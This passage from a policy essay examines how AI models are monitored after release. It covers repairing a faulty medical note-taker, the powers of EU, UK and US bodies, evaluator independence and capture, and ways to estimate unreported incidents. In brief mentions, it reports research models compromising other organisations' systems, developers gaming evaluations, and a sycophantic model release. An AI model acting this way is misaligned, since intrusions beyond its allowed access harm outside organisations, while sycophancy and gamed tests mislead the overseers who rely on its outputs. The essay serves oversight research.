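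An authority can still contact users it knows about. If a bank runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the financial regulator can order it to stop or to install a repaired version. The bank can also keep the old file in case the new version is faulty. But people who use the model to commit fraud will ignore warnings and repairs.

### Closing the case

A repair stops new errors but doesn't correct the ones already in patients' records. The new version wrote 200,000 notes before anyone understood the problem, and the 12 errors that hospitals reported are probably not the only ones. If the software firm still has the transcripts, it can redraft the notes with the old version and compare the two sets. If 1% of the notes differ over a negation, staff could read those 2,000 notes in about 170 hours, at five minutes each, and correct the records.

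Employers should urgently reconsider applicants whom the screener rejected while it ran on the faulty version, because the vacancy may soon be filled. The bank should find the letters that told customers they had approved a payment, and reopen those complaints.

The software firm also has to check that the repair worked in real use. Over the next 300,000 notes, hospitals would report about 18 errors if nothing had changed, and about three if the repaired version were as good as the old one. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. Collecting that many notes takes nine days at a million notes a month, plus some time for late reports to arrive. If the count falls only halfway, the product may have a second fault, or some hospitals may still be using the faulty version.

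Before the central body closes the case, every firm on its list should confirm which version it now uses, because a firm that doesn't reply may still have the defect. Developers that follow the Code must keep their records of a serious incident for at least five years, which helps if a similar fault appears after a later update. The hospital should tell the nurse what caused the error and how the developer fixed it, because staff who never learn the outcome of a report have little reason to file another.

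## Who does the monitoring and with what powers

In the example of the faulty medical notes, a central body looked up which other products used the same version of the model and warned their makers. No organisation in the EU, the UK or the US has been given exactly that job, though several could do parts of it. They differ in what they can see, who pays them, and whether anyone has to answer their questions.

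### A proposal from 2021

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments build their own teams and tools to monitor AI continuously, including systems already in use. Jess Whittlestone was then at Cambridge, and Jack Clark was at Anthropic, a company that such monitoring would cover.

Under one proposal, governments would choose the questions and keep the main datasets and tools, while universities and companies would do some of the work under contract. The results would then be more likely to fit the decisions policymakers have to make. Civil servants would also learn to analyse the technology and could advise other departments.

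Whittlestone and Clark gave face recognition as one example. In 2018 the Gender Shades project showed that commercial systems from three companies performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and one of them, IBM, updated its system in response. The following year NIST, the US standards institute, tested more than a hundred systems and found significant differences between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run tests like these all the time, so that policymakers could see when a system got worse.

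A footnote limits the proposal to what an ordinary customer can get, so governments would test products on sale without seeking privileged access to company information. Such testing is inexpensive and would be enough to show whether a model has started to miss the word "not". It wouldn't show how often doctors correct their notes, or what happens inside a developer's laboratory.

The incidents of 2026 exposed that second gap. Holz writes in the *Science* editorial *Who checks what AI can do?* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that research models had compromised other organisations' systems, and that nobody outside the laboratories could have discovered or verified this. The last claim is slightly too strong, because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its own servers, though it couldn't tell whose models were responsible until OpenAI came forward.

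Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments did not build this capacity, companies would increasingly know things that governments didn't, and lawmakers caught by surprise would write hurried laws. They also thought the private sector would fund its own monitoring, designed around commercial interests. Critics of today's outside evaluators say this last prediction has come true.

### Five possible monitors

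| Monitor | Access | Independence | Skill | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything about the model, but only those products it runs itself | Low | High on models, low on hospitals and banks | Low, since it already does much of the work |
| Paid outside evaluator | Whatever the contract allows | Depends on who chooses and pays it | High, but few people have it | Fees, plus the time of the developer's engineers |
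| Independent researcher | Usually what any customer gets | High, if the terms of use allow criticism | Varies | Low, often covered by grants |
| Sector regulator | Products, and the organisations that use them | Usually high | High on the sector, low on models | A team of AI specialists in every regulator |
| Central public body | Whatever the law or an agreement provides | Depends on its powers and its staff's ties to developers | Has to compete with developers for staff | One specialist team, plus contacts in each sector |

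The developer is the obvious choice to re-test its own model, because it has the tools and can fix the faults it finds. But it also has a reason not to look too hard for faults that might delay a release. OpenAI relied on good test results when it released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, even though experts were uneasy about the model.

An outside evaluator can reduce this problem, but needs more access than a customer has. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that if an evaluator can't get a version of the model without safety filters to do something dangerous, ordinary users probably can't get the released version to do it either. Failing to find the danger is much weaker evidence when the evaluator has only the access users have. Deeper access takes up the developer's time. Anthropic said that working with METR,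 an evaluation organisation, had required significant science and engineering support from its own staff.

Independent researchers can choose their own questions and have no financial reason to be lenient, but the company whose model they study can restrict their accounts. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third party AI research* reviewed the policies of seven major AI companies and notes that many companies block certain requests, which prevents researchers from uncovering safety problems. An automatic filter can't distinguish a researcher testing whether a model will write instructions for fraud from someone who plans to commit it.

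In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, examined how well voluntary evaluation was working. Its report *Under the radar?*, which drew on interviews with 16 experts, concluded that evaluations were useful but could not by themselves show that products built on a model were safe. Developers could also game the tests, for example by training on the questions. The Institute warned that in a voluntary system companies decide who gets access and on what terms, and that they tend to favour evaluations that suit their interests.

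That was a fair description of 2024. The EU can now compel developers to cooperate, but most outside evaluation still depends on the developer's consent.

### Why access is not evidence

In September 2026, several leading developers called for outside organisations to work inside their companies. This arrangement, known as embedded evaluation, gives evaluators much the same access to unreleased models, staff and documents as employees have. It would go far beyond what Whittlestone and Clark proposed.

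Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) responded to these commitments by discussing how to make the results useful. An evaluator who spends a month in a developer's offices studying whether the model could help make a poison gas learns nothing about how it handles medical notes. The public may still take the visit as a sign that the model is safe.

OpenAI's *Trustworthy third party evaluations foundations* recommends that a report specify which claim the test was designed to check and what evidence shows that the result is valid. A test might check whether a model can do something dangerous, whether its safeguards withstand attack, or how it compares with other models, and these need different set-ups. For instance, an evaluator would turn off the safeguards to find out whether a model can do something dangerous, so the result wouldn't measure how well the safeguards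 work.

The evaluator also has to publish what it finds. Suppose one model in five has a serious flaw, and an evaluator with good access finds 80% of such flaws and never raises a false alarm. Among models that get a clean report, the share with a flaw is

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 5%

If the evaluator leaves half of the flaws it finds out of its reports to keep the developer's goodwill, it reports only 40% of flaws, and the share of clean reports that are wrong rises to 0.12 / 0.92, or 13%. The share would be the same for an evaluator that published everything but had such poor access that it found only 40% of flaws. A developer that offers deep access but expects discretion in return may therefore give the public no more information than one that offers poor access and lets the evaluator publish everything.

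More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that tries to keep evaluators independent of the developers they assess. They want evaluators to control what they write and to publish their methods, findings and terms of access. They say a developer should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on the result. They also want each developer to admit several evaluation organisations and let them say where they disagree.

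*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the Forum's separate standard for independence, AEF-1, has large gaps. The standard's employment check misses evaluators who recently left a developer, used to consult for one or are waiting for a job offer from one. An evaluator must disclose that a competitor owns part of it, but the standard doesn't expressly forbid the competitor from controlling it. An evaluator's donors can also have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

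Bak-Coleman illustrates this with an invented evaluator whose sister runs the company he is evaluating. During the evaluation, she offers him a job at four times his salary. The example shows what the rules would permit, but it isn't evidence that any real evaluator has softened a finding. Bak-Coleman's most serious point is that an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, and rules about family or finances can't change that.

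The EU is considering some remedies. In its *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, the European Commission's AI Office invites experts to a January workshop on embedded evaluation. The Office asks whether evaluators should have to wait between working for a developer and evaluating it, and whether individual evaluators should rotate. It also asks when a developer may redact a report and who should grade the evaluators.

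Waiting periods would close part of the gap that Bak-Coleman found in the employment check. But evaluators would still feel pressure to be invited back as long as the developer chooses them. A public body could instead keep a list of qualified evaluators, assign one to each developer and collect the fee from the developer. An evaluator would then not lose its next job for writing a harsh report.

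### The European Union's monitoring measure

The EU has the most extensive powers of the three, but they cover less of the ordinary harm done by AI products than one might expect.

In Measure 3.5 of the EU's Code of Practice, as hosted by the Future of Life Institute, developers of models with systemic risk promise to gather information after release about what a model can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has. They use this information to judge whether the model's risks are still acceptable. The Code lists eleven example methods, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find flaws, searches of public forums and log analysis that protects users' privacy. Developers must consider the list but don't have to use every method.

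If a developer also sells products built on its model, it must monitor the model inside those products. The Code does not require it to do the same for products made by other firms. The developer in the earlier example would have to monitor its own chatbot, but not the note-taker, the CV screener or the bank's complaints system.

Developers must also give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its written reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They can skip this if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. For the full risk assessment before release, a developer may proceed without a qualified evaluator if it searches early, finds none, and allows for the extra uncertainty. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search.

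The Code forbids legal or technical retaliation against evaluators who follow its rules. A developer can normally delay an evaluator's publications by no more than 30 business days. In those six weeks or so, the note-taker would draft some 1.4 million notes, and at the error rates used earlier, the faulty version would lead to about 70 more reported errors than the old one. The delay makes sense for a security hole, which attackers could use, but an evaluator who finds an ordinary fault should be free to warn the relevant regulators at once.

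Nothing in these rules obliges a developer to choose the same evaluator again, so a critical report can still be costly.

A developer that follows the Code gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators assume it complies with the AI Act. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this a strong incentive to sign but criticises how little signatories have to publish. They need to publish summaries of their reports only for models that could pose more risk than those already on the market, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risk. A medical regulator outside the AI Office may therefore never see the results.

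### What the AI Office can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for developers. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes its powers as a series of steps:

| Article of the AI Act | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information from a developer |
| 92 | Test a model, with access that can include its source code |
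| 93 | Require a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Before it uses Article 92 or 93, the Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. EU competition authorities settle many cases similarly. The maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion.

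The Office can test a model for only two reasons. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* reproduces them. The first is to check whether a developer is complying with the Act when the information already gathered is insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. Before either kind of test, the Office consults the AI Board, where the member states meet. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

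A model that misses negations might give the Office neither reason. The developer may have met all its duties, and missed negations are not among the risks the Code names, which are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. The Code does list unreliable performance as a possible source of systemic risk. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, and the risk of a note-taking tool omitting a "not" is hardly specific to those.

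Some older models are also outside the rules for now, because developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

### How the Office has used its powers

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to start with technical talks with developers and plans to use formal powers when these talks are not enough.

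The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, who represents developers before the Office, reports that developers with systemic-risk models received additional questions.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had asked developers how they protect their models from theft and how they monitor the use of a model after release. It also asked how much access they give to outside evaluators and what they do with outside recommendations. Not every developer received these questions, since the Commission had already been in close contact with some. It separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright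 rules. A company that ignores a request receives a second one and can then be fined.

In November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about that summer's incidents. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

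All of this depends on the developers' answers. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what developers declare, such as how much computing power they used and how their models scored. This seems the right priority, because the Office can fine a developer for a false answer only if somebody can tell that it is false.

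Verification requires staff, and Soares reports that the Office had 145 in July, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, subject to the 2027 budget. In a parliamentary reply reported by Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen said that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That expertise is more relevant to the summer's incidents than to checking models' work on hospital notes.

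The Code's drafters assumed that the systemic-risk rules would apply to 5 to 15 developers, which would give the safety team two to eight people per developer. They warned in 2025 that hundreds of models might pass the law's computing threshold within a few years. They recommended 100 staff for the safety unit alone.

Christoph thinks the first few months of enforcement will decide how seriously developers take the Act. He compares it with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X and other platforms soon after that law's main duties began to apply. None of these early cases led to a fine within the first year, but he believes they still changed how the platforms behaved.

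### Who deals with the products

The AI Office supervises only a minority of AI products. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), it enforces the rules on transparency and prohibited practices for products made by the developer of the underlying model and for those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities enforce these rules for nearly all other products.

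The EU's AI Office supervises ChatGPT and can examine the model and the product together, because OpenAI made both. National authorities supervise note-takers and CV screeners made by other firms. This split is convenient for chatbot developers, but it means that no authority sees both a model and the products that other firms build on it.

Article 75 of the Act does let a national authority ask the AI Office to obtain information about a model when it can't finish investigating a high-risk system without it. The Office has 30 days to reply. This would help an authority that suspected the CV screener. But the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. Authorities will have little occasion to use Article 75 before then.

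In the other direction, information passes from the AI Office to the sectors mainly through the AI Board. Uuk reports that the Board met on 18 November, when the Commission presented an overview of technological developments, and that the next meeting should take place in early March. Meeting about every 15 weeks is often enough to compare experience, but a warning that a model update has made medical notes unreliable needs to reach the sectors much sooner.

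From December 2027, some organisations that use high-risk systems will have to assess how those systems affect people's rights and send the results to a national authority. The results would give authorities part of the register of products they need, but would not show which version of a model each product uses unless somebody adds that to the form.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has a highly skilled public evaluator with no legal powers over developers. By 2024 the government had set up a promised team in its technology department to assess AI risks across sectors. The team can compare what different regulators know, but creating it gave no one a new right to information from developers.

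The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before and after release. It was founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the government said from the start that it would not be a regulator. It can study a model that a developer agrees to share, tell the developer about a flaw, publish research and advise ministers. It can't require access, delay a release or order a repair. If a developer refuses to share a model, AISI can still test the released version as a customer, which is all that Whittlestone and Clark asked for.

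AISI also has a narrower remit than monitoring across all sectors would require. When the government renamed the Institute in February 2025, it emphasised national security and crime and said AISI would not focus on bias. The CV screener's treatment of women would therefore be a matter for the equality and data protection regulators.

AISI has no powers, but it has been better than the EU at hiring. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter described how in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute. AISI has its own head-hunters, some of whom travelled to California to approach candidates. It also hires quickly and pays technical staff far more than the civil service usually does. This brought in experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The chairs urged the Commission to copy these methods.

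The British arrangement works well as long as developers value AISI's advice. It is weaker when AISI finds a problem that a developer would rather not fix. A sector regulator can then act against the products in its field, but only if somebody tells it about the problem, and no law requires AISI to do so.

### The United States

American federal monitoring is also voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. The article accepts that CAISI's security tests may be rigorous but argues that they are not independent of the industry. It calls for a research body outside the companies that would cover privacy and the reliability of information as well as national security.

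Some states have gone further. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, and send that office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, but the law gives it no right to test a model.

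New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It places a new office to oversee the largest AI developers inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The department could learn about a fault from a developer and look for its effects in a bank, but other agencies would still be responsible for hospitals and employers.

Three major proposals are before Congress. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

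- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

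The SAFE AI Act comes closest to combining embedded evaluation with public authority. Evaluators employed by the government don't need the developer's goodwill to keep their access. But all three bills, like the EU's rules, mainly address the most advanced models and the most serious dangers.

| | Who looks across sectors | Who can compel a developer | How findings reach sector regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
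| EU | AI Office, mainly for systemic risks | AI Office | The AI Board, and requests from national authorities |
| UK | A government team; AISI for security risks | Nobody through AISI or the government team | Informal contact |
| US | CAISI, mainly for national security | Some states, for documents and incident reports | No regular route |

The last column is the weakest in all three places and would be the easiest to improve. A public body could send each sector regulator a short notice whenever it or a developer confirmed a fault that might affect products. The AI Office could start this without new powers, using information that developers and regulators share voluntarily. CAISI and AISI could do so only if their agreements with developers allowed it.

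### Is it worth the money?

A team of 100 specialists at €150,000 each would cost €15 million a year. An annual fee of €1 million from each of 15 developers would cover this, and companies of this size could easily pay it. Hospitals and banks would also have costs for checking samples and filing reports, but most of these arise whoever does the monitoring.

Specialists are harder to find. Developers can offer them far more than a government can, even one that hires like AISI. A central body can at least use them more efficiently. If ten sector regulators each hired five people to test models, they would need 50 people. A central team of 15 with one contact in each regulator would need 25, and most of the contacts would not have to be machine learning experts.

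Monitoring also takes up the time of the developer's engineers, as Anthropic found with METR. This is a good reason to reserve deep access for severe risks. Other tests, such as one for dropped negations, need only an ordinary account.

### Does it repeat what regulators already do?

A firm that makes CV-screening software may already answer to authorities for employment, equality and data protection. A central AI body could also ask the firm for the same records in a different format.

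The simplest way to avoid this is to divide the work by what each body examines. The central body would test the model once for everybody, and sector regulators would examine the products and how people use them. A hospital would file one incident report with its own regulator, which would pass on the few details the central body needs. The AI Act partly follows this division, but it gives the AI Office both jobs when the model's developer also makes the product.

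Some repeated evaluation is useful. If two evaluators each miss a fifth of serious flaws, and their misses are independent, both will miss only 4%. Their misses are more likely to be independent if they use different methods and don't use the same AI model to grade the answers. Ten regulators running the same public test on the same model would learn almost nothing more than one would. The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories therefore have a sound reason to ask for several organisations to work inside each developer.

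### Can developers capture the monitor?

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. A developer that has passed an evaluation can cite the result when something goes wrong. That result gives a rejected job applicant false assurance if the evaluators looked only at cyberattacks and weapons.

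Public bodies are open to capture too. AISI and CAISI need developers to keep sharing their models, so their position is similar to that of a private evaluator who hopes to be invited back. Staff who came from a developer may want to return to one. The AI Office's preference for private talks could also lead it to accept promises that outsiders never see.

Legal powers help with the first of these problems, since a developer can't refuse access to an office that can fine it. But they create another, because governments can pressure a regulator with enforcement powers. Soares reports that after the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". An office that expects such a reaction may hesitate to fine an American developer.

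No arrangement removes these pressures, but they affect monitors differently. A developer can withhold access from a paid evaluator, but not from a researcher with an ordinary account. A trade threat may influence the Commission, but it is unlikely to stop a hospital regulator from taking a faulty note-taking tool off the market. This is a practical reason to keep several monitors and require them to publish their findings. If the AI Office reports that a model is sound while hospitals keep finding errors in its notes, outsiders can see the disagreement and ask why.

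## Checking that the monitoring works

Published findings let outsiders see when monitors disagree, but a monitor can publish a lot without finding much. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* examines 24 compulsory studies of medicines already in use. None of the studies had a comparison group, so they couldn't show whether patients who took a drug had more problems than similar patients who didn't. In one study, 3.1% of patients had a reaction that the drug's label didn't mention, but the conclusion was "No significant new information".

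The drugs may well have been as safe as expected, but studies of this kind could easily have reached the same conclusions if the drugs had been less safe. The same doubt applies to any AI monitor that reports no problems, unless somebody has measured how good it is at finding them.

### Five measures

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of use covered | Outputs from organisations that send data, divided by all outputs | The organisations left out may have the most problems |
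| Detection delay | Days from the first faulty output to discovery by someone able to act | It leaves out faults that nobody has found |
| Share of incidents found | Incidents found, divided by the estimated total | The total is uncertain |
| Share of alarms that are real | Confirmed problems, divided by alarms investigated | It looks best when the monitor raises an alarm only in obvious cases |
| Share of findings that lead to a change | Findings followed by a repair, restriction or other remedy within a set time, divided by all findings | Trivial changes, such as a new line in a manual, can inflate it |

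Evaluators should measure coverage by the share of outputs monitored, because counting organisations gives a small clinic the same weight as a large hospital. If 90 of 100 hospitals take part but the other ten produce half of the model-written notes, the monitoring covers only half of those notes.

The average detection delay can rise when monitoring improves. Suppose a monitoring team found ten faults last year, each 10 days after it appeared. This year the team finds ten more just as quickly, and a new method also uncovers five that had gone unnoticed for 200 days. The average delay rises from 10 days to 73. Monitoring teams should therefore publish the number of faults they found alongside the delay, because reporting the delay alone gives them a reason not to look for old faults.

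When a monitor is adjusted to find a larger share of faults, a smaller share of its alarms are usually real. Suppose a model has 100 real faults in a year. A monitor that raises 20 alarms, 18 of them real, is right 90% of the time but finds only 18% of the faults. A more sensitive monitor that raises 200 alarms, 80 of them real, is right only 40% of the time but finds 80% of the faults. The second monitor is clearly better if checking an alarm takes an afternoon, but it may not be if every alarm takes a hospital's software out of use for a day.

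### Estimating the incidents nobody reported

The share of incidents found is the hardest of the five to measure, because the total includes incidents that nobody has found. Comparing two independent lists of incidents can give an estimate.

Suppose hospital incident forms record 60 medication errors by the note-taker in a year, and pharmacists separately record 40. Twelve errors are on both lists. The forms therefore include 12 of the pharmacists' 40 errors, or 30%. If they include the same share of all errors, the total is 60 / 0.3 = 200. In general, for lists of n₁ and n₂ incidents with m in common, the estimate is

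N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

The two lists together contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different errors, which is 44% of the estimated total of 200, so about 112 are missing. Because the lists have only 12 errors in common, chance has a large effect on this estimate. A standard 95% range for the total runs from about 140 to 295.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't change an error's chance of being on the other. Suppose instead that both lists include the same 20 errors from a weekly safety meeting. Of the remaining 180 errors, the forms contain 40 and the pharmacists' list contains 20, found independently. About four of these will be on both lists by chance, so the lists will have about 24 errors in common. The estimate falls to about 100, although the true total is still 200.

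The opposite problem arises if staff who have told a pharmacist feel no need to fill in a form. The overlap might then fall to six.

| How the lists relate | In common | Known errors | Estimated total | Apparently missing | Really missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12 | 88 | 200 | 112 | 112 |
| Both copy 20 errors from one meeting | 24 | 76 | 100 | 24 | 124 |
| Staff report to one or the other | 6 | 94 | 400 | 306 | 106 |

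Shared sources are the more dangerous problem, because they make a poor monitor look good. If each entry records where it came from, an analyst can set aside the 20 errors from the meeting and base the estimate on the rest. The estimate is then 40 × 20 / 4 = 200, and adding back the 20 gives 220, which is close to the true number.

Public databases of AI incidents fail the independence test badly. The two best-known, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, both draw mainly on news and trade media, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven submitters had supplied more than 70% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that such databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. A famous company's failure will tend to appear in both databases and a small firm's in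 neither, so the two-list estimate would be too low.

It can also be hard to decide whether two entries describe the same incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and found that some patterns of harm are inherently ambiguous to index. In the example, if the analyst missed four of the 12 matches, the estimate would rise from 200 to 300.

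*The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026) combined records from 128 sources into a dataset of 279,485 aviation accidents and other occurrences. Kolomiiets planned to estimate how many were missing by comparing the dataset with two worldwide compilations, but dropped the comparison because both compilations had gone into the dataset, so it would have compared part of the data with itself. A regulator that wants to use this method should keep one list out of its main database for comparison.

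A more reliable method is to search a defined set of cases for errors and compare the errors found with those reported. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) does this for two eye medicines. It compares voluntary reports of adverse reactions per 10,000 daily doses sold with the reactions found per 10,000 doses in a study that actively looked for them.

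The hospitals could do the same for the note-taker. Suppose they receive 6 error reports per 100,000 notes. Reviewers then check 5,000 signed notes against the recordings and find 5 errors of the kind staff should report, or 100 per 100,000. Reporting would then catch about 6% of these errors. With only 5 errors found, the true share could be from about 3% to 18%, but it is clearly low.

Under-reporting would also be normal by medical standards. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the drug reactions researchers detected with those doctors reported. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* gives the median share unreported as 94%, with the middle half of the estimates ranging from 82% to 98%. Reporting isn't always better for severe reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian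 study of 674 episodes of a life-threatening skin reaction, only 4% of which had been reported to the national programme. But staff at one Australian hospital had reported the reactions of 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions, so low reporting isn't inevitable.

A regime that misses 94% of incidents can still find a widespread fault. If a fault causes 50 incidents and each has a 6% chance of producing a report, there is a 95% chance of at least one report and a 58% chance of three or more. If the fault causes only five incidents, the chance of at least one report falls to 27%. Low reporting therefore matters most for rare faults, which pre-release tests are also likely to miss.

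When reporting improves, the number of reported problems rises at first, even if the product is no more dangerous. In Ghana, reports of drug reactions rose from 13 to 126 per million people between 2012 and 2018 (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023, *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*), but the country's medicines almost certainly didn't become ten times as dangerous. Buabeng and colleagues evaluated the reporting system in one municipality, including how much people reported and whether the system was useful. Monitoring systems for AI need the same kind of evaluation.

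### Planted faults and outside checks

A planted test case is an error that testers introduce on purpose, so they know the right answer. For example, a hospital could give doctors 50 draft notes about invented patients, each missing a "not", mixed in with correct ones. If the doctors catch 30, they notice about 60% of such errors. The test should use a copy of the system, since a planted error in a real record could hurt someone.

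A regulator can also test the rest of the chain. It could submit an invented incident report on a hospital's normal form and time how long a warning takes to reach a bank that uses the same model. One person at each organisation should know about the exercise, so that they can stop anyone from withdrawing a real product and keep the invented case out of the statistics.

Testing each stage separately shows which one to improve. Suppose doctors notice 60% of errors and report 20% of those they notice. The hospital forwards 80% of the reports, and the central body links 80% of those to the right model version. The share of all errors that are reported, forwarded and correctly linked is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 7.7%. If doctors reported twice as often, it would rise to 15%. If the central body linked every report correctly, it would rise only to 9.6%, so the money would be better spent on a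 simpler reporting form.

An analyst can also test a new alarm on old faults by replaying last year's data one day at a time to see when the alarm would have gone off. For medicines, *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions* lists known reactions with the dates on which the FDA changed the drugs' labels, so analysts can check whether a detection method would have flagged a reaction before the label change, when the warning would still have been useful.

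Both kinds of test cover only faults that somebody has already thought of, and these are often easier to detect than real ones. Kolomiiets had a similar problem when checking whether software had correctly merged duplicate accident records. The first 40 pairs contained no errors, but in all of them the identity of the airline or other operator had determined the match. A second sample of 30, drawn from the harder cases that the first had missed, contained four false merges. People who plant faults should include subtle ones and change them often enough that staff don't learn to recognise them.

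Outside replication means another team repeats the work without knowing the first team's answer. For instance, two reviewers could check the same 300 notes separately. If one finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with eight in common, the two-list formula gives an estimate of about 15 errors in all, 14 of which the reviewers have found. The estimate is probably a little low, because both reviewers may have missed the subtlest errors. A second team can also rerun a monitor's analysis from the monitor's data, or test the model through an ordinary account.

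The Volkswagen emissions scandal is a good argument for checks under ordinary conditions. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) cites it as a case in which one-off official checks let a company game the rules.

### What happens after a medicine is approved

Medicines have the best-documented record of safety problems that emerge after approval. According to MDedge, most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If none of 1,000 patients has a particular reaction, the rule of three implies only that the reaction affects fewer than about 3 in 1,000 people.

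Downing, Shah and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. In their 2017 study, which katheride reproduces in *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, they counted 3 withdrawals, 61 new "boxed" warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind) and 59 safety announcements after approval. These safety events affected 71 of the drugs, or 32%. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

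This is strong evidence that approval doesn't settle whether a drug is safe, but weaker evidence about how well the monitoring works, since the study can't include problems the FDA never noticed. The 4.2 years also include the time the FDA took to decide what to do. Even so, monitoring that slow would be useless for a model that its developer updates several times a year, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

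Evidence from cancer drugs suggests that actively looking for harm may uncover more of it. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, studied 52 drugs approved early, on limited evidence. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them, or 69%, after a median of 2.2 years. This figure can't be compared directly with the 32%, because it includes lesser warnings. The FDA took action on 12 of the 13 drugs whose required post-approval studies included safety analyses, compared with 24 of the other 39. Mooghali and colleagues think the active search for harm may explain the difference, but the FDA may also have asked for these analyses when it was already worried, which would produce the same pattern.

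*Longitudinal changes in the relative toxicity of FDA-approved oncology therapeutics* found that results available at approval tend to underestimate how harmful a new cancer drug is compared with the alternative. It proposes safety reviews after a set amount of use instead of a set time. If AI note-takers were reviewed every 5 million notes, one that drafts a million notes a month would be reviewed every five months, but one that drafts 50,000 a month would go more than eight years between reviews. A regulator should therefore also set a maximum interval.

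There are fewer useful numbers for medical devices. The Ada Lovelace Institute says the FDA's incident reports capture fewer risks than its reviews before sale and the monitoring it requires afterwards, but gives no failure rates. The hospital data that ECRI is collecting for the FDA may eventually provide some for AI devices.

### Accident investigation in transport

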